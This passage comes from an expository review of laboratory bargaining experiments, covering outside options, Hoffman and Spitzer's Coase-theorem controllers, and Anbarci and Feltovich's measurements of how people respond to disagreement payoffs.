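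In the informal deals that B carried out exactly, A's average share was about $1 higher with the fallbacks that favoured her than with the equal ones. Across all informal deals, the difference in her average promised share was about $2 ($15.92 against $13.89), which makes the fallbacks seem to matter more than in binding bargaining. But much of that difference comes from three deals that promised A more than $15, one of which promised her the whole $30. B broke all three promises and kept at least half each time.

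About two thirds of B players did exactly what they had agreed to do, though it usually cost them $15. The five who kept all $30 had all agreed to an equal split. That was an easy promise to make, and the best way to hide a plan to break it.

Binding deals that departed from equality took an average of 4.5 rounds of proposals with one set of fallbacks and 7 with the other, compared with fewer than two for equal splits. One pair went through 15 rounds before settling on $17 for B. Even with this persistence, few deals moved away from $15.

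### Paying for a better outside option

In all the experiments so far, the experimenter decided what the bargainers could fall back on. Outside the laboratory, people often work to improve their fallback before they negotiate. A supplier may court other customers mainly in order to get a better price from the one it already has, which is wasteful if it never sells to the others. (The same incentive exists for anyone whose share depends on a baseline that they can raise.)

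Morita and Servátka (2018), in *Investment in Outside Options as Opportunistic Behavior*, ran a bargaining experiment with 202 students in New Zealand. A seller started with 10 tokens and could spend them on an outside option worth 25, 35 or 65 tokens, depending on the group. A buyer then made a single offer for dividing 100 tokens. A seller who refused got the outside option if he had bought it and nothing otherwise, while the buyer got nothing. Each buyer wrote down two offers in advance, one for a seller who had invested and one for a seller who had not.

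If players are selfish, a seller should accept any offer that at least matches the value of his outside option, so the buyer should offer exactly that value, or nothing if the seller has no option. All three options are worth more than they cost, so every seller should invest.

| Value of the option | Sellers who invested | Average offer without the option | Average offer with it | Investors who refused |
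|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 15 of 34 | 37.9 | 39.7 | 2 of 15 |
| 35 | 20 of 35 | 38.1 | 43.9 | 2 of 20 |
| 65 | 27 of 32 | 45.1 | 56.2 | 9 of 27 |

Even sellers with no option were offered far more than nothing, which reduced the value of buying one. The 25-token option cost 10 tokens and raised the average offer by less than 2. The 35-token option raised it by about 6, so it didn't pay for itself either, unless a seller was worried about an unusually low offer. Only the 65-token option was clearly a good purchase. It guaranteed 65 tokens, while a seller who did not buy it could expect about 55, including the 10 he kept. Half of the sellers who could buy one of the two smaller options still did.

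The offers fit deal-me-out fairly well if the starting point is the usual offer in such games instead of an exact half. The median offer to a seller with a 25-token option was 40, the same as without the option. With the 65-token option, the median was 65. The 35-token option was the exception, because it raised offers by a statistically significant amount even though it was worth less than the average offer to sellers without it.

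Split-the-difference does much worse, predicting offers of 62.5, 67.5 and 82.5 tokens, each more than 20 above the group's average offer. But the average offer rose by about 0.41 tokens for each token added to the option, not far from the 0.5 in Nash's formula, so the slope alone is misleading here too.

In the 65-token group, the nine sellers who refused had been offered an average of 46 tokens. It made sense for them to take 65 instead, but each pair lost 35 tokens as a result. A buyer who offered 66 would have kept 34. Many of these buyers seem to have thought that about half was a reasonable offer, even to someone who could get nearly two thirds by walking away.

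Morita and Servátka ran a second experiment in Sydney to test whether buyers made low offers because they resented the investment. In one treatment, the seller chose whether to invest and in which of the three options. In the other, a computer chose at random. Buyers knew which procedure applied and wrote down an offer for each possible outcome.

Given the choice, 28 of 32 sellers bought the 65-token option. Buyers offered them 58.1 tokens on average, compared with 64.8 when the computer had picked that option. For the two smaller options, offers did not differ significantly depending on whether the seller or the computer had chosen. Buyers offered 34.0 tokens to sellers who had decided not to buy an option, compared with 26.3 to sellers whom the computer had left without one.

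In strategic theory, the source of an outside option should not matter. A seller who can walk away with 65 tokens should refuse 50 whether he chose that option or a computer assigned it, and a buyer who punishes him with a low offer mostly hurts herself. Sellers refused ten of the 26 offers they answered when they had chosen the 65-token option themselves, and two of 13 when the computer had assigned it.

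### When a refusal is also an exit

Morita and Servátka use "outside option" for the payoff a person receives if bargaining fails, and note that other economists call this a disagreement payoff. Outside options and disagreement payoffs are hard to tell apart in their game. The seller's 65 tokens are an outside option because he decides whether to refuse, but they are also what he gets without a deal, since he cannot refuse and keep bargaining.

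In Rubinstein's model, a small outside option has no effect because its holder would rather wait for her turn to propose. This game has only one offer, so she has nothing to wait for, and even a small option should set the price. The 25-token option did little because buyers were already offering about 38 tokens to sellers with no option. The offers therefore look like deal-me-out even though the strategic argument for it does not apply to this game.

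When a responder refuses a single final offer, the proposer receives his fallback whether he wants it or not. If both players are selfish, theory predicts that this fallback will not affect his offer, as long as he can get more by making a deal, because the responder's decision depends only on her own fallback. Two experiments reviewed by Morita and Servátka contradict this prediction in opposite directions. In Eckel and Gilles's experiment, proposers with higher fallbacks kept more. In Sopher's, both players made proposals before chance determined whose would count, and the players with lower fallbacks demanded more.

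The experiment by Dufwenberg and colleagues gives each pair both kinds of fallback. Player A can choose Out, but B receives his $5 only if A does so. When the fallbacks change from $5 each to $10 for A and nothing for B, A's chosen exit improves and B's imposed payoff disappears at the same time. The binding deals barely changed, so neither change had much effect there, but the experiment can't show whether one would have mattered more under a procedure with real pressure to agree.

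The three later designs support the prediction for chosen exits better than the prediction for imposed payoffs. Options worth less than the usual share had little effect on most deals, and the 65-token option raised the typical offer to 65 tokens. The strategic account is worse at explaining why people leave, why buyers care who chose the option, and why equal splits persist when waiting is free. None of these three experiments ends bargaining by chance or at a deadline and then pays both sides a fixed amount, which is when Nash's formula predicts that every extra dollar of fallback should affect the deal.

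## Early measurements of how far people use a strong fallback

Some of the earliest evidence on very unequal disagreement payoffs came from a 1982 experiment on the Coase theorem by Elizabeth Hoffman and Matthew Spitzer. The theorem holds, roughly, that people who can bargain freely will reach the arrangement with the largest total gain, whoever holds the legal right. If a dog kennel's noise costs a neighbour more than it would cost the owner to stop it, the noise should stop even if the law permits it, because the neighbour can pay the owner to keep the dogs quiet. The law then affects only who pays whom, and how much. To test whether the total gain depended on who held the right, Hoffman and Spitzer gave one person in each pair a large advantage, so their data also show how people used it.

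### A controller who could take most of the cake

McAdams (1998) describes the design in a review of experimental law and economics. Two students sat in a room with a list of numbers, each of which stood for a payment to A and a payment to B. A coin flip made one of them the controller, who could choose a number without the other's consent. The other student could try to influence the choice, for instance by offering part of their own payment. If the two signed an agreement to share the money differently, the experimenters paid them accordingly. One of the lists looked like this:

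| Number | A gets | B gets | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | $12 | $12 |
| 1 | $4 | $10 | $14 |
| 2 | $6 | $6 | $12 |
| 3 | $8 | $4 | $12 |
| 4 | $9 | $2 | $11 |
| 5 | $10 | $1 | $11 |
| 6 | $11 | $0 | $11 |

Number 1 has the largest total, so the cake is $14. If the talks fail and A is the controller, a selfish A picks number 6, keeps $11 and leaves B with nothing. As shares of the cake, their disagreement payoffs are therefore about 0.79 and 0. If B is the controller, B can take $12, or about 0.86 of the cake. (Anbarci and Feltovich put this figure at 0.83. For a second list, they give 0.81 and 0.08 with one controller, and 0 and 0.85 with the other.)

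The controller's right resembles an outside option, since she decides when to stop talking, but it also imposes a payoff on the other person. Either way, the theory predicts that she won't accept less than she can take alone. With A as controller, deal-me-out gives her $11 and split-the-difference gives her $12.50. An equal split of the $14 would give her $7, which is $4 less than she could take alone.

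Many controllers accepted less than they could have taken alone. McAdams reports that more of them split the money evenly than received at least that amount. Over half of the experiment's 114 bargains ended within a dollar of an even split. The 114 appear to include groups of three, some with two controllers, so this is not an exact rate for one controller facing one other person. Pairs still almost always chose the number with the largest total payment, 23 of 24 when both people saw the whole list and 19 of 20 when each saw only their own payments.

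Anbarci and Feltovich note that, taken at face value, these results suggest that even a fallback above half the cake has little influence on the deal. They doubt that this holds in anonymous bargaining, because Hoffman and Spitzer's subjects met face to face and had to sign a record sheet together. A controller who wanted $12.50 had to ask another student, in person, to accept $1.50. Having subjects meet was a reasonable choice for a study of legal disputes, since most such bargaining happens face to face. But it makes the equal splits hard to interpret, because some controllers may have given up money to avoid an awkward conversation.

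Controllers may also have misunderstood their right, or doubted that they were meant to use it. In the instructions, the experimenters invited the other person to work towards a "mutually acceptable joint decision", which could suggest that they expected a compromise. Winning a coin flip also gave controllers little reason to feel entitled to $11. McAdams adds that nobody told the controllers that the law gave them the right to choose, although the experiment was supposed to represent legal entitlements.

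### Higher stakes, practice and permission

Harrison and McKee (1985), in *Experimental Evaluation of the Coase Theorem*, repeated the basic design but first gave some subjects practice in a different game. In the practice game, both people had to agree on a number. If they did not, they got either a random payoff or nothing, so neither could secure a large payment alone. When these subjects later became sole controllers, they received at least what they could have taken alone in 13 of 17 bargains, and accepted less in the other four. The practice may have taught them what the controller's right was worth, since they had just bargained without it.

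Harrison and McKee also found that sharing depended on the size of the surplus. Nine of 15 bargains ended in what McAdams calls altruistic divisions when the available surplus was $1, but only one of nine did when it was $2. The drop is large, but it comes from very few bargains, and both amounts are small. It suggests that some of the sharing in the 1982 experiment happened because it cost little, though a controller there who accepted an even split of the $14 gave up $4 or $5.

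In a 1985 follow-up, Hoffman and Spitzer proposed that many subjects had thought an even split was fair because a coin flip was such an arbitrary way to choose the controller, so they chose some controllers by a short game instead. In some groups, they also said that the winner of the coin flip or game had "earned" the right to be controller. Anbarci and Feltovich interpret this statement as making clear that using the position was acceptable. Without it, 61 per cent of bargains ended in nearly even splits. With it, the figure was 50 per cent after a coin flip and 32 per cent after the game. According to McAdams, the statement had a significant effect, while the method of choosing the controller had only a weakly significant one.

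However, controllers who were told that they had earned the right still did not use it fully. Anbarci and Feltovich point out that even with both the game and the statement, the favoured player (the one with the higher disagreement payoff) earned less on average than that payoff. Subjects again bargained without anonymity, so it is unclear how much of the remaining generosity was due to embarrassment.

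Standard bargaining solutions have no term for what the experimenter says about who earned what. Roth (1986), in *Laboratory Experimentation in Economics*, observed that experimenters must settle many details that theoretical papers never mention, and that many of these details have an important influence on behaviour. Here, a short statement combined with the game cut the proportion of nearly even splits by about half, so measurements of how people respond to a fallback partly reflect the instructions they were given.

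### Trial costs and default clauses

Bargainers can respond to a disagreement payoff in the predicted direction even when they are not told they earned it. In 1988, Don Coursey and Linda Stanley had pairs of students bargain anonymously over 100 tokens, as if they were settling a lawsuit. If they failed to agree, they went to a trial that cost 40 tokens and was decided by a random draw. Each side paid its own costs under the American rule, while the loser paid both sides' costs under the British rule.

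Split-the-difference predicts how far this change should move the settlement. Suppose each side's own costs are 20 tokens and the plaintiff has a 25 per cent chance of winning. Under the British rule, the loser pays all 40 tokens, so the plaintiff expects to pay 30 and the defendant 10. Under the American rule, each pays 20. The change therefore lowers the plaintiff's disagreement payoff by 10 tokens and raises the defendant's by 10, so the settlement should move 10 tokens in the defendant's favour. If the plaintiff has a 75 per cent chance of winning, it should move 10 tokens in her favour.

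The settlements followed this pattern, at least in direction. McAdams reports that the British rule favoured the defendant more than the American rule did only when the plaintiff's chance of winning was below 50 per cent. Coursey and Stanley also tested a rule that made plaintiffs pay both sides' costs if they did no better at trial than the defendant's last offer. This rule can only worsen the plaintiff's fallback, and settlements under it favoured defendants more than those under the American rule did.

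In another experiment from 1988, by Stewart Schwab, students negotiated a labour contract covering wages, holidays, noise and the firm's right to move work to another plant. By default, the firm could move the work for some pairs but not for others. The negotiators often changed this default when doing so was efficient, but union negotiators still got significantly better contracts overall when it favoured them, and management did significantly worse. McAdams says economic theory predicts that a mere presumption like this will not affect distribution. Schwab's explanation was that bargainers acted as if they had to buy the right from whoever held it at the start. The students bargained for part of a course grade instead of money, so their incentives may have been weaker than in the other experiments.

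### Turning the response into a percentage

Counting equal splits shows how many people ignored their fallback, but not how much the average deal changes with it. To measure that, an experimenter has to vary the fallback and compare the change in the deals with the predicted change.

In Hoffman and Spitzer's list, split-the-difference predicts that A's share rises from $1 to $12.50 when control passes from B to A, an increase of $11.50. Suppose that half the pairs follow this prediction and the other half always take $7 each. A then gets $4 on average when B is the controller and $9.75 when A is, an increase of $5.75, or 50 per cent of the predicted one. The percentage would be the same if every pair moved halfway from the equal split to the prediction, so an average response cannot show whether everyone uses a strong fallback partially or some people use it fully and others not at all.

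Charles Kahn and Keith Murnighan's 1993 experiment, whose results fit game theory poorly, as noted earlier, allows a comparison over a much wider range of predictions. They varied five features: the discount factor, the risk of breakdown, the second mover's outside option, who moved first, and whether a player could opt out unilaterally. Each had two possible values, which makes 32 combinations, or cells. Some of these changes should not affect the outcome, so the 32 cells have only 16 distinct equilibrium predictions.

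The response is the observed difference between cells as a percentage of the predicted difference. If theory predicts that the first mover will earn 40 per cent of the cake in one cell and 60 per cent in another, but first movers actually earn 45 and 55 per cent, the response is 10 points out of 20, or 50 per cent. With many cells, the response can be measured by the slope of the best-fitting line when the observed averages are plotted against the predictions. Anbarci and Feltovich do not state their formula, but this is the natural way to read their percentages. Across four measures (each player's payoff and initial demand), subjects responded by between 48 and 88 per cent of the predicted amount.

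Predictions can be inaccurate even when the percentage is high. Suppose that theory predicts shares of 20 and 60 per cent, and players get 36 and 68. The observed difference is 32 points, which is 80 per cent of the predicted 40, although the predictions were too low by 16 and 8 points. The slope measures how well a theory predicts changes, and it ignores an error that is the same in every cell. This is how Kahn and Murnighan could largely reject the theory's predictions even though one of their measures responded by 88 per cent of the predicted amount.

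The range of 48 to 88 per cent also reflects more than how people use their disagreement payoffs. It combines responses to patience, the risk of breakdown, outside options and the advantage of moving first. If subjects reacted strongly to patience and hardly at all to their fallbacks, the total could still be well above zero. For the same reason, it cannot show whether forced breakdown had a larger effect than a chosen exit, though the experiment varied both the risk of breakdown and the right to opt out.

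### Eleven pairs of disagreement payoffs

Sven Fischer, Werner Güth and Kerstin Pull studied disagreement payoffs in isolation in a 2007 experiment. They used a version of the Nash demand game in which each player names an ambitious demand and a second one to fall back on. If the ambitious demands add up to no more than the amount being divided, each player receives what they asked for. If not, the same test applies to the second demands, and if those also exceed the amount, both players get their disagreement payoffs. A player can therefore ask for a lot at first without immediately risking the whole deal.

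Subjects faced eleven pairs of disagreement payoffs. Whenever one player's payoff rose, the other's fell by the same amount, so the two always had the same total, here called k. If a player's demand changes by α per unit of her own disagreement payoff and by −β per unit of her opponent's, then

x₁ = a + αd₁ − βd₂ = a + αd₁ − β(k − d₁) = (a − βk) + (α + β)d₁,

where a is a constant. A straight line fitted to her demands and her own disagreement payoffs thus has a slope of α + β, which is the combined effect. But the data cannot show how much of it comes from her own payoff and how much from her opponent's, because the two never changed separately.

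Split-the-difference predicts that moving one dollar of fallback from a bargainer's opponent to her will raise her share by one dollar, a slope of 1.

Fischer, Güth and Pull mainly asked whether behaviour differed between this game and an ultimatum game, so the combined effect comes from later calculations by Anbarci and Feltovich, whose results differ. Their 2017 manuscript gives about 0.71 for the ambitious demands and 0.78 for the second ones, while their 2011 draft gives about 0.38 and 0.41 for the same experiment.

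The older figures are close to half the newer ones, possibly because the demands were measured against a different variable. When one dollar of fallback moves from one player to the other, the gap between their disagreement payoffs changes by two dollars, so a slope measured against the gap is half as large as one measured against a player's own payoff. This cannot be the whole explanation, because halving 0.71 and 0.78 gives about 0.36 and 0.39, which do not match the older figures. Both sets of figures are below the predicted response, but they imply quite different behaviour. Moving a dollar of fallback to a player raises her second demand by 78 cents if the slope is 0.78, but by only 41 cents if it is 0.41.

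### What a weak responder asks for

In an ultimatum game, one player makes a single offer, as in Morita and Servátka's experiment, and if the other refuses, both get their disagreement payoffs. A selfish proposer should offer only as much as the responder's disagreement payoff, so the offer should rise by a dollar for each dollar that payoff rises.

Anbarci and Feltovich calculate that proposers in Fischer, Güth and Pull's ultimatum game adjusted their demands by 76 per cent of the predicted amount. In a 2013 ultimatum-game experiment, Heike Hennig-Schmidt and colleagues found much weaker responses. Proposers' offers changed by 45 per cent of the predicted amount, and the lowest offers that responders would accept changed by 55 per cent.

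The 55 per cent figure could mean that responders with a strong fallback settled for too little, or that responders with a weak fallback asked for too much. Suppose that a responder with no fallback insists on $3 out of $10, and that the lowest offer she will accept rises by 55 cents for every dollar of fallback. With a fallback of $4, she insists on $5.20, which is more than she would get by refusing. She would accept less than her fallback only if it exceeded about $6.67. Her lowest acceptable offer therefore rises just over half as much as predicted, even though over most of the range she never accepts less than her fallback. Hoffman and Spitzer's controllers did accept less than their fallback when they split the $14 equally, because they could have taken $11 or $12 without anyone's agreement.

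## Anbarci and Feltovich's 2013 experiment with randomly drawn disagreement payoffs

Fischer, Güth and Pull's data could not separate a bargainer's response to her own disagreement payoff from her response to her opponent's. Anbarci and Feltovich (2013) avoided this problem by drawing the two payoffs separately at random. Their design also fits Nash's formula, because both sides received a fixed, known payment if they failed to agree. In *How sensitive are bargaining outcomes to changes in disagreement payoffs?*, they report that people responded only about half as much as theory predicts to each disagreement payoff, their own and their opponent's.

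### Why separate draws give two slopes

Suppose Ann and Ben each bargain over £20 against a series of strangers. Ann asks for 60p more for every extra pound of her own disagreement payoff and ignores her opponent's. Ben asks for 30p more for every extra pound of his own disagreement payoff and 30p less for every extra pound of his opponent's. Fischer, Güth and Pull could not have told Ann and Ben apart, because each would ask for 60p more if a pound of disagreement payoff moved to them from their opponent.

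Because the two players' disagreement payoffs are drawn independently, an analyst can compare rounds in which one player's payoff differs and the other's is the same. When a player's own payoff rises from £5 to £9 and the opponent's stays at £3, Ann asks for £2.40 more and Ben for only £1.20 more. When the opponent's payoff rises from £1 to £5 and the player's own stays the same, Ann's demand does not change and Ben's falls by £1.20.

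Random draws seldom produce such matched rounds, so Anbarci and Feltovich used regressions, which find the slopes that best fit all the rounds together. Because the draws are independent, the regressions can separate the effect of a player's own disagreement payoff from the effect of the opponent's. Favoured players with £9 face opponents whose disagreement payoffs are the same, on average, as those of the opponents faced by favoured players with £5.

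For agreements, however, the separation is less informative than it looks. Suppose every player's share rises by α per unit of her own disagreement payoff and falls by β per unit of her opponent's. The two players' shares then add up to a constant plus (α − β)(d₁ + d₂). If the pair divides the whole cake, this total must equal the cake for every draw, which requires α = β. Ann's way of bargaining could not describe both sides of every deal, because any money one player gains must come from the other. In the Nash demand game, the two demands need not add up to the cake, so α and β can differ.

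### The design

The experiment had 108 subjects, in eight sessions at the University of Aberdeen. Subjects bargained for 40 rounds against changing opponents, in either the Nash demand game or an unstructured bargaining game that lasted up to 90 seconds. The cake was £5 or £20. In every round, the favoured player's disagreement payoff was drawn at random from 25 to 45 per cent of the cake, and the other player's from 5 to 25 per cent. Both players knew the size of the cake and both disagreement payoffs before they started bargaining.

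With a £20 cake, the favoured player received between £5 and £9 if there was no deal, and the other player received between £1 and £5. Together they always stood to gain at least £6 from a deal. Split-the-difference gives the favoured player between £10 and £14, depending on the draws, so it would be easy to see if agreements responded fully to the disagreement payoffs. Deal-me-out gives both players £10 whatever the draws, because no disagreement payoff reached half the cake.

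For the same reason, an equal split never gave anyone less than disagreeing would have, so people who simply liked equal splits could agree to them in all 40 rounds without losing money. Anbarci and Feltovich changed this in their next experiment.

Anbarci and Feltovich's subjects had 90 seconds to bargain, and a hurried pair might settle on an equal split because it is the quickest deal to propose. In a separate experiment, Karagözoğlu and Kocher compared a 90-second deadline with a ten-minute one. As Anbarci and Feltovich describe the results, time pressure mainly changed how often people failed to agree and how often they agreed at the last moment. The splits were not substantially different, so the short deadline is unlikely to explain much about the terms Anbarci and Feltovich's subjects agreed on.

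### How often they agreed

In a February 2011 draft, Anbarci and Feltovich report that about 58 to 61 per cent of pairs made compatible demands in the demand game, while 83 per cent reached a deal in free bargaining. This gap is to be expected from the rules of the two games.

At the middle of the two ranges, the disagreement payoffs are 35 and 15 per cent of the cake, which leaves the other half as surplus. A pair that fails to agree over £20 therefore loses £10. If failures were about equally common with large and small surpluses, the average pair lost about £4 to disagreement in the demand game and £1.70 in free bargaining. Pairs in the demand game also lost any money left unclaimed when their demands were compatible.

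Failures to agree also make average earnings a misleading measure of how people bargain. Suppose a favoured player asks for £10 in every round, whatever the draws, and her demand clashes with her opponent's 40 per cent of the time. If her disagreement payoff rises from £7 to £9, she earns 80p more on average, because she collects the extra £2 whenever the demands clash. That is 40p per pound of disagreement payoff, not far below the predicted 50p, even though her bargaining hasn't changed. To see whether people take advantage of a higher disagreement payoff, one has to look at their demands or the deals they make.

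Looking only at agreements also has a drawback in the demand game, because high demands are the most likely to be incompatible. If some players respond strongly to a high disagreement payoff by demanding a lot, many of their demands will be missing from the agreements. This matters less in free bargaining, where five in six pairs agreed and players who had asked for too much could still lower their demands.

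### The size of the response

In the February 2011 draft, the effect of a player's own disagreement payoff on agreements in free bargaining is +0.280 and the effect of the opponent's is −0.287, compared with theoretical predictions of +0.5 and −0.5. Anbarci and Feltovich later summarised the published results for free bargaining as effects of about 0.3 in magnitude. They also gave approximate figures for the demand game.

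| | Own effect | Opponent effect | Combined effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split-the-difference | +0.5 | −0.5 | 1 |
| Deal-me-out, or always splitting equally | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Demand game | about +0.2 | slightly weaker than −0.2 | about 0.4 |
| Free bargaining (agreements) | +0.280 | −0.287 | 0.567 |

The draft and the published article agree closely on free bargaining, where the combined effect was a little under 60 per cent of the predicted effect. In the demand game it was roughly 40 per cent, and the difference between the two games was statistically significant. The published abstract's "about half" is a fair summary of both results, but it doesn't show how much the bargaining procedure mattered.

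These numbers are evidence against both simple rules in the table. Subjects responded to their disagreement payoffs, whereas under deal-me-out they would have ignored them. In the binding deals that Dufwenberg and colleagues studied, where player A could choose to opt out and the talks had no deadline, the combined effect was only about 0.06. The two experiments differ in too many ways to attribute the whole gap to how the fallback comes into play, but the gap is in the direction that strategic theory predicts. A payoff that arrives when time runs out affects the deal even if it is well below half the cake.

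But the effect is also far too small for split-the-difference. Differences in bargaining skill cannot explain why, since they leave the combined effect at 1. (Anbarci and Feltovich also tested risk aversion, random error and fairness motives as explanations.)

The demand-game estimates show whether subjects attended to both disagreement payoffs. Someone who looked only at her own would have an opponent effect of zero. The opponent effect was only slightly weaker than the own effect, so on average subjects lowered their demands when the opponent's disagreement payoff rose almost as much as they raised them when their own did. If they had not, every increase in one player's disagreement payoff would have pushed the sum of the two demands further above the size of the cake and caused more clashes.

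Fischer, Güth and Pull's subjects responded more strongly, with a response of about 0.71 to 0.78 on the newer of the two calculations. They could fall back on a second demand, which made a high first demand less risky. In a few cases, one player's disagreement payoff was also above half the cake. Either difference might explain some of the gap, so the two results do not contradict each other.

Anbarci and Feltovich found that the response to disagreement payoffs was about 50% larger in free bargaining than in the demand game. This difference is more of a surprise for theorists, some of whom, including Binmore and Brian Skyrms, have argued that the demand game already captures the important features of bargaining. If so, letting people exchange proposals should make little difference to the terms they agree on.

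One reason is that asking for more than half is risky in the demand game, where incompatible demands end the bargaining without a deal. In free bargaining, a favoured player can propose £12 of a £20 cake, see that her opponent refuses, and still accept £10 a few seconds later. An earlier experiment by Feltovich and Joe Swierzbinski also found more agreements close to an equal split in a game resembling the demand game than in one resembling free bargaining.

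### A £20 cake with fallbacks of £7 and £3

Since £7 and £3 are the midpoints of the two ranges, this case also gives an idea of the average deal. The surplus is £10, so split-the-difference gives the favoured player £12 (£7 plus half the surplus) and the other player £8.

This calculation assumes that two players with equal disagreement payoffs would split the cake equally. It uses the average of the two effects, 0.2835, because any gain in one player's share is an equal loss in the other's. The favoured player then gets £10 plus 0.2835 times the £4 difference between the disagreement payoffs, or £11.13, and her opponent gets £8.87. The estimates therefore imply that the favoured player got about 56 per cent of the cake in a typical agreement, compared with the 60 per cent that theory predicts.

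If the higher fallback rises by £2, to £9, theory predicts that the stronger player's share will rise by £1, to £13. The estimates imply a rise of about 57p, to £11.70. If the weaker player's fallback rises by £2 instead, the estimates imply that the stronger player's share will fall by about 57p, to £10.57, while theory predicts a fall of £1.

In the demand game, the same £2 would raise her demand by only about 40p and lower her opponent's by slightly under 40p.

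The favoured player's deal falls short of the prediction by (1 − c)/2 times the difference between the two disagreement payoffs, where c is the combined effect. With c at 0.567, she gets about 22p less than predicted for every pound by which her disagreement payoff exceeds her opponent's. The shortfall is 87p when the disagreement payoffs are £7 and £3, and £1.30 when they are £9 and £3.

In free bargaining, an extra pound in a player's disagreement payoff raised that player's earnings by about 28p when the pair agreed and by the full pound when they did not. Pairs agreed in 83 per cent of rounds, so the average gain was about 40p, assuming that a small change in the disagreement payoff does not alter the chance of a deal.

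### More of the cake, less of the surplus

In these deals the favoured player takes home more money than her opponent but gains less by agreeing. With fallbacks of £7 and £3, she gets £11.13, or 56 per cent of the cake, which is only £4.13 more than she would have had without a deal. Her opponent gets £8.87, a gain of £5.87, so the favoured player receives 41 per cent of the surplus.

The same calculation for other draws on a £20 cake gives the figures below for the favoured player. Split-the-difference would give her half the surplus in each case.

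| Fallbacks | Surplus | Predicted deal | Estimated deal | Estimated share of the surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £5 and £1 | £14 | £12 | £11.13 | 44% |
| £7 and £3 | £10 | £12 | £11.13 | 41% |
| £9 and £5 | £6 | £12 | £11.13 | 36% |
| £9 and £3 | £8 | £13 | £11.70 | 34% |
| £9 and £1 | £10 | £14 | £12.27 | 33% |

In the first three rows, the favoured player's disagreement payoff is £4 higher than her opponent's, so her predicted and estimated deals do not change. Her share of the surplus still falls, because the shortfall stays at 87p while the surplus shrinks. In the last row, her advantage over her opponent is largest. She takes home the most money there, but he gets twice as much of the surplus as she does.

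Judging by the money she received, the favoured player in the last row seems to have used her power well, but her opponent gained more relative to the disagreement payoffs. Nash's rule compares these gains, and by that measure the subjects systematically favoured the weaker side.

### Four times the money, and 40 rounds of practice

If people settle for too little because the amounts are trivial, they should respond more to their fallbacks when the stakes rise. With a £5 cake and fallbacks of £1.75 and 75p, the predicted split is £3 and £2, but the free-bargaining estimates give about £2.78 and £2.22, so the favoured player forgoes 22p. With the £20 cake and fallbacks in the same proportions, she forgoes 87p, which gives her more reason to hold out.

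In another version of the paper, Anbarci and Feltovich (2011) describe the under-reaction as severe and report it for the larger cake as well as the smaller one. The published abstract describes the result as robust to "moderate" changes in stakes. That qualifier is apt, because a student may well give up 87p to avoid an argument with a stranger but behave differently when negotiating a salary, where the same proportional shortfall could be worth thousands of pounds a year.

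Anbarci and Feltovich found the same under-response in early and late rounds. New subjects may well begin with an equal split while they work out what the disagreement payoffs are for. After 20 or 30 rounds they should understand them, having seen new payoffs in every round and probably having collected some after failing to agree. Simple confusion is therefore an unlikely cause, though the result does not rule out slow learning. Because both opponents and payoffs kept changing, subjects had no chance to settle into a particular uneven split with the same person.

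### Did the random draws weaken the response?

A subject whose £7 disagreement payoff came from a random draw may feel she has done nothing to deserve more than her opponent. Hoffman and Spitzer had found that controllers shared less when the instructions said they had earned their position. A similar reluctance to exploit an unearned advantage could have reduced the effects that Anbarci and Feltovich measured.

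Feltovich (2019), in *Is earned bargaining power more fully exploited?*, tested whether people respond more to their bargaining position when they have earned it. The experiment used both the demand game and free bargaining, with three treatments. In the first, disagreement payoffs depended on how well subjects did on a real-effort task. In the second, subjects did the task but received random disagreement payoffs. In the third, they received random disagreement payoffs without doing a task, as in the 2013 experiment. Subjects responded more to their bargaining position when they had earned it than when they had done the task and received a random payoff. Among subjects with random payoffs, those who had done the task often responded more than those who had not, but this difference was usually insignificant.

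The random draws probably lowered the 2013 estimates, but not by much if the increase in Feltovich's experiment is a guide. Anbarci and Feltovich, drawing on an earlier version of that study, describe the increase as small but significant, whereas closing the gap in free bargaining would take an increase of more than 0.4 in the combined effect. Outside the laboratory, fallbacks usually depend on both effort and luck. A worker who searched for months to get a second job offer may press her advantage somewhat harder than a student who drew a high number.

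## Anbarci and Feltovich's 2018 experiment: when an equal split would cost one side money

In Anbarci and Feltovich's 2013 experiment, people responded to changes in their fallbacks about half as much as theory predicts. Every fallback was below half the cake, so an equal split never left anyone worse off than having no deal. If one player had a fallback of £6 and the cake were £10, an equal split would cost that player £1. If people respond weakly only because equal splits are attractive and cost nobody money, the weak response should disappear once one player has dominant bargaining power, meaning a fallback above half the cake.

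Earlier experiments could not test this. Fischer, Güth and Pull had too few cases of dominant bargaining power, and Hoffman and Spitzer had few or none without it. Anbarci and Feltovich designed an experiment with plenty of both, and published it in 2018 as the final version of *How fully do people exploit their bargaining position?*

### Earning a fallback by coding words

The 176 subjects, mostly students at the University of Aberdeen, completed ten rounds. In each round they had five minutes to turn strings of random letters into numbers, using a key on the screen, and earned 15p for every "word" they coded correctly. In five of the rounds they kept this money. In the other five it became their disagreement payoff, and they bargained with a stranger over £10. Half the subjects played the Nash demand game and half bargained freely.

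Dominant bargaining power required a fallback of more than £5, or at least 34 words. To make it likely that one person in a pair would reach this number but not both, Anbarci and Feltovich gave one of them shorter words. These averaged 3.5 or 4.5 letters, depending on the round, while the other person's averaged 6.5 or 7.5. Someone who coded 119 letters in five minutes would finish 34 words of 3.5 letters and earn £5.10. At the same speed, someone with words of 6.5 letters would finish 18 and earn £2.70. (If both people had earned more than £5, they would have had nothing to gain from a deal.)

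Subjects learned how many words their opponent had coded but were not told that the tasks differed. A player with a high fallback could therefore easily believe that she had earned it through skill.

As intended, some pairs had a player with dominant bargaining power (105 of 440, or 24 per cent), and the two fallbacks never used up the whole cake. About half of the people with short words passed £5 on the easier version of their task, compared with 3 to 7 per cent on the harder one. Whether a pair had a dominant player therefore depended heavily on the difficulty level the experimenters set.

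Free bargaining lasted up to 120 seconds. Subjects could exchange proposals but not messages, and either could press a button to end the talks, which gave each their fallback. Running out of time does not seem to explain most failures, because two thirds of the bargainers who failed to agree made no proposal in the last 30 seconds.

### Equal splits become rare

Pairs reached agreement 62 per cent of the time in the demand game and 80 per cent of the time in free bargaining. The table gives the percentage of these agreements that were equal splits.

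| | No dominant bargaining power | Dominant bargaining power |
|---|---|---|
| Demand game | 53.8% | 5.3% |
| Free bargaining | 42.3% | 7.7% |

The drop is large and statistically significant in both games. Only 53 pairs in the demand game and 52 in free bargaining had a dominant player, so each percentage in the right-hand column represents at most six deals. Hoffman and Spitzer's controllers often split the money evenly at a cost of several dollars, but they bargained face to face. The anonymous bargainers in Aberdeen hardly ever split the money evenly, even though doing so would have cost some of them as little as 10p.

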